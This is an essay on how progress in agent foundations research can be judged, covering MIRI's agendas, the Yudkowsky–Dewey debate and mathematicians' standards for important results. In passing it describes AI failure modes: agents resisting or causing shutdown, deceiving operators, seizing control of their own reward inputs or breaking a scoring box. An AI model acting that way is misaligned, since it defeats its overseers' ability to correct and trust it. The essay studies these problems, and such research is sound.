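# Judging progress in agent foundations research: criteria and evidence

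## What agent foundations research is and why its progress is hard to judge

Agent foundations uses mathematics and philosophy to study idealized reasoning, decision-making and goal pursuit. Most of its researchers hope to make advanced artificial intelligence (AI) safe. An agent, loosely, is something that takes in information, forms a picture of the world and picks actions that serve its goals, as a person does. Nobody has a precise definition that covers every case, and finding one is part of the work. Alex Altair (2023), in *My research agenda in agent foundations*, describes the aim as a set of formal definitions from which people could work out how agents may act and how to build them safely, and likens it to what Newton did for moving bodies.

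The name "agent foundations" and the first list of problems come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. MIRI made this work its focus in 2013, and in December 2014 it published a technical agenda by its researchers Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein. The agenda got its present title in July 2016, according to MIRI's *Revisions*, a log of changes to its papers.

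Soares and Fallenstein (2014) argued in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* that testing alone cannot justify trust in a system smarter than its makers. They cite an experiment in which a search program, told to make an oscillator, turned the tracks of a circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. They use chess to illustrate what theory can contribute. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because the position on the board does not determine the next move. Claude Shannon answered this argument in 1950 by describing chess as a search through a branching tree of moves. Searching the full tree is infeasible, but Shannon's description gave programmers the concepts they needed to devise shortcuts and explain why they should work. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a theory that would provide similar concepts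 for intelligence in general.

A second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016), set out eight problems closer to the learning systems of the time. In its announcement, *New paper* (2016), MIRI described its staff as splitting their time about equally between the two agendas. MIRI then turned mainly to engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020. According to MIRI (2024), it scaled back its alignment research in late 2020 and 2021. Its Agent Foundations team left at the end of June 2024 to continue independently. MIRI's stated reason was that Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had sponsored the team, had become pessimistic about significant results arriving in time.

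In 2026 the field consists of independent researchers and small groups. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), whose compilers spent about two hours on each entry, names eight people under agent foundations, including Abram Demski, Altair and Sam Eisenstat. Iliad's *Announcing* gives a planned attendance of about 35 for the field's own conference, at Carnegie Mellon University in March 2026. Iliad scheduled a broader meeting in Berkeley that August, on mathematical approaches to alignment, with room for 150 to 200 people. AFFINE, a month-long seminar for newcomers, took thirty participants in its first round, and its mentors included Demski and Vanessa Kosoy.

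### The problems MIRI named

Ordinary probability theory assumes that a reasoner knows every logical consequence of its beliefs. Suppose a reasoner has the complete plans of a Rube Goldberg machine that drops a ball into one of two chutes. The plans determine which chute the ball lands in, but the machine is too intricate to trace, so the reasoner has to guess. This is called *logical uncertainty*, which is uncertainty about things that follow from what one knows but take too much work to derive. MIRI wanted to know what makes such guesses reliable.

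*Naturalized induction* concerns a learner that is physically part of the world it is learning about. In the classic ideal of learning, which Ray Solomonoff described in 1964, the predictor is outside its world. It receives one bit at a time and considers every computable world that could have produced the bits, giving more weight to simpler worlds. A robot is part of its world, so it has to consider only worlds that contain a robot running its own program, and nobody had formally specified which worlds those are. MIRI paired this with *ontology identification*, the problem of locating the objects of a goal in a model of the world. For example, a machine told to make diamond, defined as an arrangement of atoms, needs some way to find the atoms if its best model of the world is written in quantum physics.

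In *decision theory* the standard example is a prisoner's dilemma against an exact copy of oneself. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. The copies cannot influence each other, so ordinary causal reasoning recommends defection. But they run the same program and will choose alike, so the only possible outcomes are mutual cooperation and mutual defection, and cooperation is better. The difficulty is to say what "would happen" if a deterministic program made a choice other than the one it does make. Soares and Fallenstein add harder variants, such as one where the copy matches the original only 98% of the time.

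*Vingean reflection*, named after the novelist Vernor Vinge, is reasoning reliably about agents smarter than oneself. An AI that designs a smarter successor cannot check every action the successor will take, because if it could, the successor would not be smarter. The AI has to trust the successor on general grounds, for instance that the successor reasons as the AI does and that the AI's own reasoning is sound. This inference is hard to justify in formal logic because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent and sufficiently powerful system cannot prove its own consistency.

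MIRI and the grantmaker Open Philanthropy called these four areas "highly reliable agent design", or HRAD. The agenda had two more areas. *Error tolerance* is mostly about *corrigibility*, an agent's willingness to accept correction or shutdown from those responsible for it. The toy version of the problem is to find preferences under which an agent stops when someone presses its shutdown button and has no incentive to cause or prevent the press. *Value specification* is the problem of giving a system the goals its designers intend. A system told to cure cancer might kidnap test subjects. A system that learns from examples labelled "good", many of which show happy people, might conclude that humans value human-shaped things that look happy, and build animatronics.

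MIRI's own chart places seven of the eight problems in the 2016 agenda under error tolerance. Five of them are informed oversight (training a system to help its overseer assess it), robust imitation of humans, impact measures (rewarding few side effects), mild optimization (stopping when a goal is well enough met) and averting the incentives to deceive operators or compete for resources. The other two are *ambiguity identification* and *conservative concepts*, which are easiest to tell apart using MIRI's example of a cooking robot that finds the fridge nearly empty and considers cooking the cat. With ambiguity identification, the robot detects that its training never settled whether cats are food and asks, while with conservative concepts it assumes they are not. The eighth problem, generalizable environmental goals, concerns goals defined by the state of the world rather than by the system's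 sensory data, so it overlaps with ontology identification.

### Why ordinary measures fail

Much of machine learning has benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a score. Agent foundations has none, apparently because a good benchmark for agents would need the definitions the research is trying to find. The nearest candidate is the universal measure of intelligence that Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed in 2007, which scores an agent by how much reward it collects across computable environments. Soares and Fallenstein thought this was the right type of formalization but that it measured the wrong quantity. Reward in that measure is a function of what the agent observes, so an agent with a very high score would probably be the kind that seizes control of its own inputs.

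The systems under study are also idealized, or do not exist yet. In *Agent foundations*, Altair (2025) writes that he finds it hard even to imagine how experiments would bear on his work, since powerful agents are not available to test and existing models do not display what he wants to understand. A commenter on the post disagreed, arguing that humans exist and current AI models are cheap to query. If a theory of agency offers no insight into either, the commenter saw little reason to trust it about the first powerful systems. Another reader responded by citing Turing machines and Einstein's thought experiments, and was told that physicists had rigorously tested their ideas afterwards. The exchange ended without agreement on what a relevant test would be.

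Progress is also hard to judge because results come slowly. In his 2023 agenda, Altair expected even incremental results to take years and hoped for a substantial body of them after six. One reader worried in response, "how would we know if we were making real progress?" The organizers of AFFINE argue that in an unsettled field, the only way to produce legible results predictably within months is to accept somebody's framing of the problem too early. If they are right, a researcher's publication record over a year or two is weak evidence for or against progress.

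Few people can judge agent foundations research, partly because Soares and Fallenstein deliberately chose "uncrowded" problems, meaning ones that no large community was already working on and that ordinary AI research might never solve. Rice and Manheim (2022) note in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path* that the research touches philosophy, mathematics and computer science, but none of these disciplines has embraced or fully evaluated it.

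### Proposed criteria

What would count as success depends on what the research is for. Its supporters have given different reasons for doing it, which Issa Rice and David Manheim sorted into four arguments. The weakest, *incidental utility*, is that the research helps people understand something relevant to safety, with no claim that it matters more than other work. Wei Dai, for example, has defended decision theory as a way to understand how flawed decision procedures in AI could fail. *Deconfusion*, the argument most common among MIRI's staff, is that people are too confused about what agency is to make advanced AI safe, and that becoming less confused would help even if it produced no exact theory.

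The other two arguments need an exact theory, meaning one precise enough to build further theories on. Rice and Manheim illustrate this with the attempt to derive inflation and recessions step by step from individual preferences. Under *precise specification*, the theory has to let people build at least one advanced AI whose reasoning they understand and whose actions they can predict satisfactorily. Under *prediction*, it has to let them understand and predict roughly what any agent will do, including one that emerged from opaque machine learning. Demski has said he expects the first kind of theory to be possible, without necessarily claiming to work towards it. John Wentworth, a researcher outside MIRI, works towards the second, though critics have sometimes attributed that goal to MIRI. Critics doubt both that an exact theory exists and that it would be useful.

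So the same result can be a success under one argument and nearly irrelevant under another. For example, clearing up a paradox about counterfactuals is progress in deconfusion, but it doesn't help anyone predict an arbitrary neural network until someone connects the two.

Rice also keeps a list of concrete signs of success on Issawiki, *List of success criteria for HRAD work*. It has seventeen entries, most of them correlated, according to the page. Almost all describe some use in future AI systems, such as helping programmers predict, explain or fix faults. Only a few, such as resemblance to the work of Turing, Shannon and Bayes, could be assessed before such systems exist. No entry mentions theorems or publications. The proposals, together with the evidence researchers themselves offer, fall into four groups.

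**New theorems** count as progress if they are correctly proved, previously unknown, and address a question about reasoners or agents that matters to the field. The 2014 agenda could already cite some. Mihály Bárász and colleagues had shown that programs able to read each other's source code can cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma without becoming exploitable. Will Sawin and Demski had shown that no computable procedure can approximate a particular, otherwise desirable, assignment of prior probabilities to logical sentences. Theorems are misleading when their definitions don't fit what they are meant to describe. Solomonoff's mathematics is sound, for example, but it describes a predictor that is not part of its world. The number of theorems is also becoming a less informative measure of progress. The organizers of AFFINE observe that AI systems have become very good at well-specified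 technical mathematics but remain weaker at finding the right question, which leaves the choice of definitions as the scarce part of the work.

**Resolved paradoxes or confusions.** This kind of progress lets people state a question they previously could not, or removes an apparent contradiction, as happened with Poe's puzzle about chess. Altair keeps a list of cases that a good account of optimization should sort out, including a ball rolling downhill, a bottle cap that holds water in, and biological evolution. He adds an outside check, which is whether the researcher can convince others. One who never can may still be wrong, however clear the matter feels. This criterion is risky because the feeling of clarity is private and a small group can share a mistake. Yudkowsky has pointed to the opposite error, in which reviewers may mistake a real advance for a trivial one. He expects the ideas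 that end up in safe AI to have cores so simple that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem would think them obvious.

**Predictive or practical use.** The clearest case would be an engineer using a result in agent foundations to predict or fix a fault in a real system. In one entry on his list, Rice imagines the theory helping AI programmers avoid a blunder like the C language's null-terminated strings, a way of marking where text ends that has caused many security holes. Because the theory describes idealized agents, someone would also have to find approximations that run on real machines and keep the ideal's attractive properties. A use can be real without depending this directly on the theory. Explaining a fault afterwards is much easier than predicting it, and even a false theory could be "a useful source of inspiration", another entry on the list. Lack of use is also ambiguous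 evidence, at least for work aimed at machines nobody has built.

**Adoption by others** is strongest as evidence when people outside the original group build on a result in work that would fail if the result were wrong. Citations and conference talks are weaker evidence, especially in a field whose own meeting fits in one seminar room, because the same few people may be writing, reviewing and citing the papers. Outsiders may also take up a result for reasons unrelated to AI safety. If a game theorist extends the work on programs that read each other's code, that shows the work is interesting game theory but leaves open whether it is useful for AI safety. Neglect is also hard to interpret when the problems were chosen because few people worked on them. The loss of a sponsor can be just as ambiguous. When MIRI parted with its Agent Foundations team in 2024, it called some of the team's work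 "stellar" and gave the pace of AI as the reason for stopping.

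## Conceptual clarity and practical use as rival standards

Two of these criteria, resolved confusions and practical use, can lead to opposite conclusions about the same work. MIRI's researchers mostly appealed to resolved confusions when defending their work. Daniel Dewey, who led Open Philanthropy's work on technical AI safety, gave more weight to practical use. A forum debate in 2025 and 2026 repeated much of this disagreement.

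### The case for clarity

In a 2016 email, written shortly before Open Philanthropy sent several MIRI papers out for review, Yudkowsky described what he thought progress looked like. Soares (2016) published excerpts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*. Yudkowsky wrote that progress in AI safety "mainly looks like progress in conceptual clarity" and gave the off switch as an example. In his account, people first joke that they want AIs to have an off switch but that holding it might be dangerous. Then they realize that the joke raises an open problem, which MIRI's researchers call utility indifference. This is the shutdown-button problem from MIRI's agenda, approached by making the agent expect to do equally well whether or not someone presses the button. Next, someone solves the problem for an idealized agent with unlimited computing power. Much later, someone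 finds a version of the solution that works with the machine learning methods of the day.

Yudkowsky counted it as a lot of progress just to recognize that a problem is harder than it looks. He and Fallenstein had noticed that Stuart Armstrong's original proposal for utility indifference "completely failed to work", but anyone who has seen the proposal and its flaw knows not to assume that an off switch is easy. Yudkowsky thought much of the benefit to the world came from spreading that kind of awareness, which takes no difficult mathematics.

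If MIRI's current solution to a problem involved a hard-looking proof, he took it as a sign that the researchers were "flailing around" and using complicated results to understand a confusing subject slightly better. He expected usable ideas to have simple cores, as in Judea Pearl's causal models, where the central idea is simple even though the theorems about it are not. He expected the complicated parts of MIRI's work to be of no use in real AI systems.

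Yudkowsky wrote this before the reviews, so it can't be an excuse for bad ones, but it does make a single review hard to learn from. A reviewer may mistake an advance for something trivial, and a proposal that fails may still have made the problem clearer.

MIRI had offered a sharper test of clarity in a 2015 post by Soares: whether you could write a program that solves the problem if you had a computer the size of Jupiter. If the task is to answer questions about pictures, and a box supplies the pictures and scores the answers, the program can try every hypothesis about the box up to some level of complexity, discard those that conflict with what it has seen, and give the answers that should score best according to the rest. (The box has to be indestructible, because otherwise the best plan is probably to break it open and change the score.) Nobody can write even such an impractical program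 for the diamond-making machine. Ontology identification is unsolved even with unlimited computing power, so researchers are missing a concept they need to solve it.

MIRI cited historical examples as evidence that conceptual understanding leads to practical use. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation before electronic computers existed. Andrey Kolmogorov gave probability theory a formal basis after hundreds of years in which people had reasoned themselves into paradoxes. Probability theory lets an engineer see that a system can never learn something to which it initially assigned zero probability, even though nobody tries to build a perfect Bayesian reasoner. Practical results can take a long time. In chess, forty-six years passed between Shannon's paper and the program Deep Blue. MIRI also argued that until researchers understand a problem formally, they may be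 unable to tell when they are making progress on it. If that's right, they need some conceptual clarity before they can usefully measure progress.

### Dewey's case for use

Writing in 2017, Dewey agreed that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfying, mostly for the reasons MIRI gave, and that people should worry about any advanced AI whose workings they couldn't describe. But he had doubts about the kind of description HRAD aimed for, which he called "complete axiomatic". By this he meant a set of axioms that fully describes some aspect of reasoning, and that researchers choose because the axioms or their consequences are desirable in themselves.

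Dewey could find no case of anyone using such a description to predict, explain or fix a problem in a real AI system, or to design a system that avoids one. His main test case was AIXI, Marcus Hutter's definition of an ideal agent, which extends Solomonoff's predictor by always choosing the action with the highest expected reward. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told Dewey that AIXI was a useful source of inspiration, but MIRI was claiming much more for HRAD. He allowed that people might not have tried hard enough to apply such theories, and said that serious attempts were most likely to change his mind.

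Dewey also doubted that anyone would find the approximations such a theory needs, though he had gathered no evidence on this. The theory's concepts also might not suit the systems people build. One could perhaps describe a neural network that predicts its next input as an approximation of Solomonoff's predictor without learning anything about how the network works or might fail.

Dewey attached probabilities to these judgments, with question marks beside some of them. He put the chance that HRAD would apply to early advanced AI at about 25%. Taking into account that few AI researchers had become advocates of HRAD, he estimated a roughly 20% chance that a mature HRAD would significantly help people build aligned systems if there were little other alignment research. But he was about 75% confident that alternatives looked more promising, especially training systems to reason in ways that match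 human examples or win human approval. If those worked, HRAD would have little to add, so he lowered his final estimate to around 10%.

The final figure is higher than the 5% that plain multiplication would give (a quarter of 20%), which makes sense if the two judgements are linked. Dewey thought the alternatives might need parts of HRAD, such as logical uncertainty, to be reliable. In that case, HRAD would be useful and the alternatives would be less promising without it.

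These are forecasts about a finished theory, so they are little evidence of how far HRAD had got by 2017. Someone could accept the 10% and still think MIRI was solving its problems quickly. Dewey still wanted enough HRAD work to continue for people to find out whether he was wrong, and he thought MIRI was about the right size for that. Much of his remaining confidence came from the possibility that advanced AI would look unlike the machine learning of 2017. The strongest systems of 2026 grew out of that machine learning, so by his reasoning the figure should now be lower.

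Soares replied that AIXI was a poor test because it combined ideas that AI researchers were already using, such as penalties for complexity and search through a tree of options, and so added little for anyone who knew the parts. He pointed to the work of Shannon, Turing and Bayes as better examples of useful basic theory. Bayesian arguments help people justify methods in machine learning, and he expected a good theory of logical uncertainty to help in a similar way. These examples show that theory can help, but Dewey had asked about complete descriptions of AI systems, and probability theory is a general tool that took shape over centuries.

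Soares also used null-terminated strings, which Rice later put on his list, to illustrate the sort of mistake he feared. C's designers could instead have stored the length of each piece of text at its front, and in the early 1970s the choice looked small. The example is good evidence that small early choices can cause serious problems later, but weaker evidence for the value of foundational research, because the safer option was already available and C's designers needed no new theory to choose it.

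When Dewey asked which failures a given HRAD topic would prevent, MIRI's side answered that there usually isn't a simple match between topics and failures. On this view, a better grasp of counterfactual reasoning, for instance, should help people understand the first advanced systems generally, and so help them deal with deception, unstable goals and other faults. That may be true, but it gives an outsider no particular fault to check.

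### The argument resumes

In *Agent foundations* (August 2025), Altair gave a new defence of working without experiments. He describes his subject as not quite science and not quite mathematics. He wants to understand real agents by almost entirely mathematical means. Chemists needed experiments because everyday experience fits far too many theories of matter. He thinks agency is more like computation, which doesn't depend on what the computer is made of. People have already seen plenty of agents, so he needs to understand the information he already has.

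In the longest comment, a critic whose name is no longer shown attacked the comparison with computation, arguing that people remember the elegant mathematics that later proved useful and forget the far larger amount that didn't. Computation may also be unusual in having such a neat formal theory, and nobody has shown that agency is like it. The critic then pointed out that Altair does lack information about how well the systems people want to align can be described as agents. Humans fit that description only in some respects. This is the critic's strongest point, since it is hard to see how reading and proving theorems alone could settle the question.

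A reader called aysja objected that most experiments are forgotten too, and that a few great successes can justify an approach with a high failure rate. One of aysja's examples was Schrödinger's prediction that the hereditary material would be an "aperiodic crystal". The critic replied that a failed experiment is useful because it eliminates a theory. Someone who only proves theorems may never find out that the definitions were wrong for the purpose.

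Altair had also written that Turing studied computation in order to build better computers. Two readers doubted this, and one recalled from Andrew Hodges's biography that Turing developed his theory to settle a question in pure mathematics posed by David Hilbert. Altair agreed that he wasn't very confident of his version. The correction weakens the analogy, because agent foundations researchers are trying to solve a practical problem by thought alone, and Turing's case no longer shows that this can work. It still shows that a theory can be right before anyone has a use for it.

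Nate Showell compared the field to string theory. He said string theorists put their subject out of reach of experiment by studying extremely high energies, and agent foundations researchers do the same by studying idealized superintelligent systems. Altair called this a misconception. He said he was after a theory of agency in general, one that "can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems". Showell asked for examples of such predictions. Altair had none yet, but Cole Wyeth, another researcher, offered one. He had predicted that language models would do reasonably well, without extra training, at predicting data drawn from Solomonoff's distribution over computable sequences, and they apparently did. Wyeth called the connection "very loose". The result suggests that the sort of description Dewey mentioned may be partly accurate, though nobody has yet used it to find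 a fault.

Altair's answers narrowed the disagreement considerably. By "experiments" he had meant things like running machine learning code, and he said he constantly worries about whether his assumptions match reality. He has worked on the theory for a little over three years, expects it may take a few more, and intends to apply it once it makes strong claims. *My research agenda in agent foundations* had already named possible uses, such as telling whether a machine learning system is or contains an agent, which would help with safety evaluations. Altair and his critics therefore agree that the theory must eventually be useful, but disagree about whether it needs testing along the way.

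*Alignment needs empirical evidence* (2022) draws on the history of science to argue for testing early. Theory is valuable because it generalizes, but historically it seems to have needed a large base of evidence and constant exchange with practice. The parable *‘Empiricism!’ as Anti-Epistemology* warns against relying on past results alone. In it, the spokesman for a Ponzi scheme points out that every past investor got back 144% after two years, and dismisses doubts about the future as mere theory. But projecting the past returns forward also takes a theory. Similarly, tests on today's AI systems are evidence about much more powerful ones only if there is some reason to think the two are alike.

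Mateusz Bagiński left open whether the theory of agents resembles computability, where proof was enough, or the study of complex systems, where people can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour. Fernand0 rejects any middle position in *Toward a paradigm for agent foundations*, a 2026 series of forum posts, arguing that either agency has a self-contained theory, as computation does, and needs no empirical grounding, or there is no such field and the experiments belong to whatever replaces it. One reader answered that a theory meant to solve alignment must at least describe present examples of the problem. Fernand0 thought this desirable but not strictly necessary, since people might understand some simpler kind of powerful agent well enough to avoid the dangers of the messier ones. Fernand0's dichotomy is too strict, because researchers who don't yet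 know which definitions to use can learn from observation which ones to drop, even if the observations don't appear in the finished theory.

### Whether clarity can be checked without a use

By the standard of practical use, agent foundations fails if its mature theories don help anyone predict or repair a real system. It is hard to decide when to apply this standard. Dewey expected that if the work was ever going to apply to advanced AI, some early results should apply to existing AI, and judged that way, the record was poor by 2017. Altair would wait until there is a theory to test. That is reasonable for one person a few years into a project, but less reasonable as a rule for a field that MIRI made its focus in 2013, because without a deadline, a lack of uses could never count against the field.

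The field fails Yudkowsky's standard of clarity if its questions stay as vague as they were, or if its solutions keep getting more complicated and no simple core appears. The standard is therefore more demanding when applied to a decade of work than it looks when applied to one paper.

Researchers can check some gains in clarity without having an application in mind. One test is whether anyone can write the program, given a Jupiter-sized computer to run it on. Another is whether an idea has become precise enough to refute. The joke about the off switch was too vague for that, but Armstrong's proposal was precise enough for Fallenstein and Yudkowsky to show that it didn't work.

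Standard puzzles also help in judging progress. In Newcomb's problem, a reliable predictor has put money in a closed box only if it expected you to leave a second, smaller prize alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, and people who follow it tend to find the box empty. In the medical version, a gene causes both a harmless habit and a disease, and evidential decision theory recommends giving up the habit even though this doesn't prevent the disease. Soares listed among MIRI's results a simple rule that does better than causal decision theory in the first case and evidential decision theory in the second, a claim anyone can check with pen and paper.

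Turing and Church defined computability very differently, but their definitions turned out to cover the same functions, which gave the concept further support. Researchers have no comparable agreement about what an agent is.

None of these checks can show that a clear idea is about the right thing. AIXI passes the Jupiter test for any task with a tamper-proof score, yet Dewey could find no practical use for it. In 2016 Soares accepted that MIRI's choice of problems rested on mathematical intuitions very hard to convey to outsiders. He hoped these intuitions would become easier to judge as MIRI built up a record of solving the problems or failing to.

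## How mathematicians and theoretical computer scientists recognize important results

Mathematicians also choose problems by intuitions that outsiders find hard to check, and they mostly have no experiments to rely on. They can prove their results, but a proof only shows that a result is true. Most true statements interest nobody, so mathematicians need other ways to decide which results matter.

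### Many kinds of good mathematics

In *What is good mathematics?*, Terence Tao lists twenty-one senses of "good", including solving a major problem, explaining a subject well and choosing a worthwhile goal. He sees no obvious way to rank them, and he thinks that what a field should value depends on its state. A mature field can develop general theories rigorously, while a newer one may do better to try conjectures and rely partly on heuristics.

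Tao describes several ways a field can look busy while heading for decline. For example, it can keep recasting old results in more technical frameworks without producing breakthroughs, or accumulate astounding conjectures with no hope of proving any. Critics could suspect agent foundations of either problem, and counting its theorems wouldn't reveal whether it was only recasting old results.

His example of success is Szemerédi's theorem, which says that any set containing a fixed positive share of the whole numbers, however small, contains evenly spaced sequences (such as 5, 11, 17, 23) of any finite length. Paul Erdős and Pál Turán had conjectured this. Klaus Roth proved it for sequences of three numbers with methods from Fourier analysis, and Endre Szemerédi proved the full statement by purely combinatorial means. In doing so, Szemerédi found a method of approximating huge networks by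 simple models, which turned out to have many other uses. Hillel Furstenberg then found a completely different proof by translating the theorem into a statement about how often a system that changes over time returns to an earlier condition. His method led to new theorems about whole numbers and a better understanding of such systems.

Tao tentatively takes this as a sign that mathematics that is good in one sense tends to lead to mathematics that is good in others. His example is a famous success, so it can't show how often promising connections lead nowhere.

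### Understanding and its risks

In *On proof and progress in mathematics*, William Thurston argued that mathematicians succeed when they enable people to think more clearly and effectively about mathematics. His own career had taught him that theorems don't guarantee this. As a young man he proved a series of dramatic results about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Within a couple of years people were leaving the subject and advising students to stay away, because Thurston was "cleaning it out". He thought plenty of good questions remained, but his papers were hard for newcomers to read, and others in the field wanted understanding and some credit of their own as well as answers.

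Thurston later conjectured that all three-dimensional spaces have a certain geometric structure, and proved it for a large class of them. The idea went against thirty years of trends in topology, and topologists needed a while to understand what it meant and why it was relevant. This time he sent out notes, eventually to about 1,200 people, and many of them ran seminars to work through the details.

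Thurston's standard resembles Yudkowsky's conceptual clarity, except that Thurston puts more weight on whether other people come to share the understanding.

Thurston was replying to Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn, whose paper *Theoretical mathematics* had named his geometric theorem as a cautionary case. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that people who quote Thurston often forget this. Jaffe and Quinn argued that proof does for mathematics what experiment does for science. It corrects speculation, and the search for it often turns up something unexpected. Without proof, fields can collapse or stall. The Italian school of algebraic geometry collapsed after a generation of brilliant speculation. Henri Poincaré's 1895 paper on topology was full of important ideas, but it claimed too much and proved too little, and real development didn't begin for another fifteen or twenty years.

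Jaffe and Quinn weren't only worried about error, since Poincaré's insights were apparently right. When a theorist claims a result without fully proving it, others can't tell which parts to rely on, and whoever supplies the proof gets little credit. Jaffe and Quinn wanted authors to label speculation as speculation and leave a major share of the credit to whoever proves it. A respondent in *Responses to "Theoretical Mathematics"* accused them of a "sanitized view" under which mathematics would have lost Leonhard Euler's work with divergent series. But labelling would not have stopped Euler, and it takes very little effort.

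The comparison between proof and experiment only partly holds in agent foundations, because a proof can't show whether a definition of "agent" fits the systems people are worried about. Pure mathematicians often don't need this kind of check, because they judge definitions largely by how useful they are to other mathematics.

Results about idealized agents risk succeeding only as mathematics. Jaffe and Quinn describe a similar outcome in string theory, which one of Altair's critics compared to agent foundations. The physicists involved had no experiments to test their ideas, so mathematicians became their "experimental community", and the great successes that followed were in mathematics, not physics.

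### New definitions in computer science

In March 2008, ten theoretical computer scientists, including Richard Karp, Shafi Goldwasser and Scott Aaronson, published a letter called *On evaluating conceptual contributions* (Aaronson, Borodin et al., 2008). They complained that the committees choosing papers for the field's conferences gave most weight to technical difficulty and treated simplicity as a drawback. They thought conceptual advances suffered because a good idea seems obvious once people understand it, and they suggested asking a reviewer who calls a paper obvious, "was it obvious to you before reading this article?" Yudkowsky made much the same complaint about reviewers in 2016.

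Aaronson's post of the letter, *Statement on conceptual contributions in theory*, drew over a hundred comments. Gil Kalai disagreed with the letter because he thought the bar for claimed conceptual breakthroughs should be high, and he noted that the best such papers had usually been technically strong too. Rahul Santhanam supported the letter but warned that it can take decades to settle whether an idea is significant. An anonymous commenter doubted that reviewers would agree on which ideas were important, and added that even if they did, they could all be wrong.

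The committee for that year's STOC, one of the two leading conferences, had already added a paragraph to its call inviting papers that "raise important problems". According to Computational Complexity (2008), a blog about the field, its members also tried to count a simple proof in a paper's favour. In 2010 a new conference, Innovations in Computer Science (ICS, later ITCS), began in order to promote conceptual work. In *innovating an innovative conference on innovation*, Lipton (2011) thought the talks at its first two meetings were not so different from those at the older conferences. He hadn't attended, but if he was right, selecting new ideas is harder than asking for them.

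NP-completeness shows that a new definition can do things a hard proof may not. Suppose somebody asks you to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. You can quickly check a given list of 300 names, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is much faster than trying every possible group of 300. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly. A problem in NP is *NP-complete* if a computer can quickly translate every other problem in NP into it, so a fast method for this one problem would give fast methods for all of them.

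In the early 1970s Stephen Cook and Leonid Levin independently showed that such problems exist. Cook's example was satisfiability, which asks whether some choice of true and false values makes a logical formula true. The proof works because checking a solution is a computation, and a formula can describe each step of it. Karp then translated satisfiability into other problems, including the one about groups of friends. After that, anyone could show that a new problem in NP was complete by translating one known complete problem into it.

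Theorists proved hundreds of problems NP-complete in the 1970s, as Fortnow (2009) recounts, and the number is now in the tens of thousands, according to Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026). They didn't need a proof that these problems are hard, and that question, P versus NP, is still open. The definition of NP-completeness was useful because it connected problems that had seemed unrelated and because other people could use it in their own work.

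STOC accepted Cook's paper in 1971, so its reviewers saw at least some merit in it. But reviewers rejected Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff's paper on zero-knowledge proofs several times before STOC accepted it in 1985. These proofs let someone show that a statement is true without revealing anything else, and they are now a basic part of cryptography. Neither case suggests that a reviewer's first impression is strong evidence of a result's importance compared with how others later use a definition.

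### Cheap proofs

In 2026 AI systems began proving famous theorems in large numbers. *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that on October 6 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts that solved 372 open problems, under 10% of those it had given its system. One manuscript proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that many optimization problems are hard even to solve approximately. A proof-checking program had verified the proof, but apparently no human understood it. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) quotes Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years and found the paper impossible to read without AI help.

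*The Referee Was Right, and So Was Lean* (2026) uses the term "understanding debt" for the gap between knowing that a theorem is true and understanding why. It argues that a method can be applied to the next problem only if a person understands it. That may be too strong now that AI systems can also reuse methods. But the same gap can arise with proofs written by people. As a graduate student, Lance Fortnow spent many hours checking every step of a handwritten proof by Johan Håstad. He recalls in Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026) that he "had nothing" when his adviser asked for the intuition behind it.

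Until recently, someone who proved a hard theorem had usually understood something new, so theorems were a fair measure of insight. *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (Braverman, 2026) argues that this is no longer true and that mathematicians now have to decide for themselves which questions deserve attention. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) reports that a group of theory faculty want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, and to test more thoroughly whether the candidate understands them.

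Experts could still rank the new theorems. On November 23 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof that VP ≠ VNP, a statement about two functions of a square grid of numbers. To compute the *permanent*, you choose one entry from each row so that no two share a column, multiply the chosen entries, and add up the products for all possible choices. The *determinant* is the same except that half of the products get a minus sign. The minus signs allow shortcuts that avoid going through every choice, so the determinant is far easier to compute. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant asked whether the permanent also had a shortcut using only addition and multiplication. Anthropic's proof shows that the number of these operations needed to compute the permanent must grow faster than any polynomial in the size of the grid.

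Fortnow called the proof that VP ≠ VNP the most important result of the year in computational complexity, "for now" (*VP ≠ VNP*, Computational Complexity, 2026). Theorists had long seen answering this question as a major step towards proving that problems are hard. Fortnow thought the proof offered no technique for settling P versus NP, which concerns more powerful kinds of computation. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, raised his confidence that P ≠ NP only from 95% to 96%.

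Both of them judged the theorem by its place among questions that people already cared about, and it made no difference that a machine had proved it. The question came from definitions Valiant had given nearly fifty years earlier. A large human research programme, geometric complexity theory, had grown up around a version of it, but the proofs used essentially none of that programme's methods. An admired theory can therefore address the right question without being needed to answer it. Fortnow couldn't say what the result meant for the programme's future.

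Another result that autumn removed support from earlier work. The Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) said that the time needed to solve 3-SAT, a restricted form of satisfiability, grows exponentially with the number of variables. Many theorists had used it as an assumption. It implies, for instance, that no method for finding a group of *k* mutual friends is much better than trying every group of that size. In October OpenAI refuted ETH with a faster algorithm. As Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the hypothesis's consequences can still be true even if the hypothesis is false. Theorems of the form "if ETH, then this problem is hard" are still correct, but they no longer give a reason to think the problem is hard.

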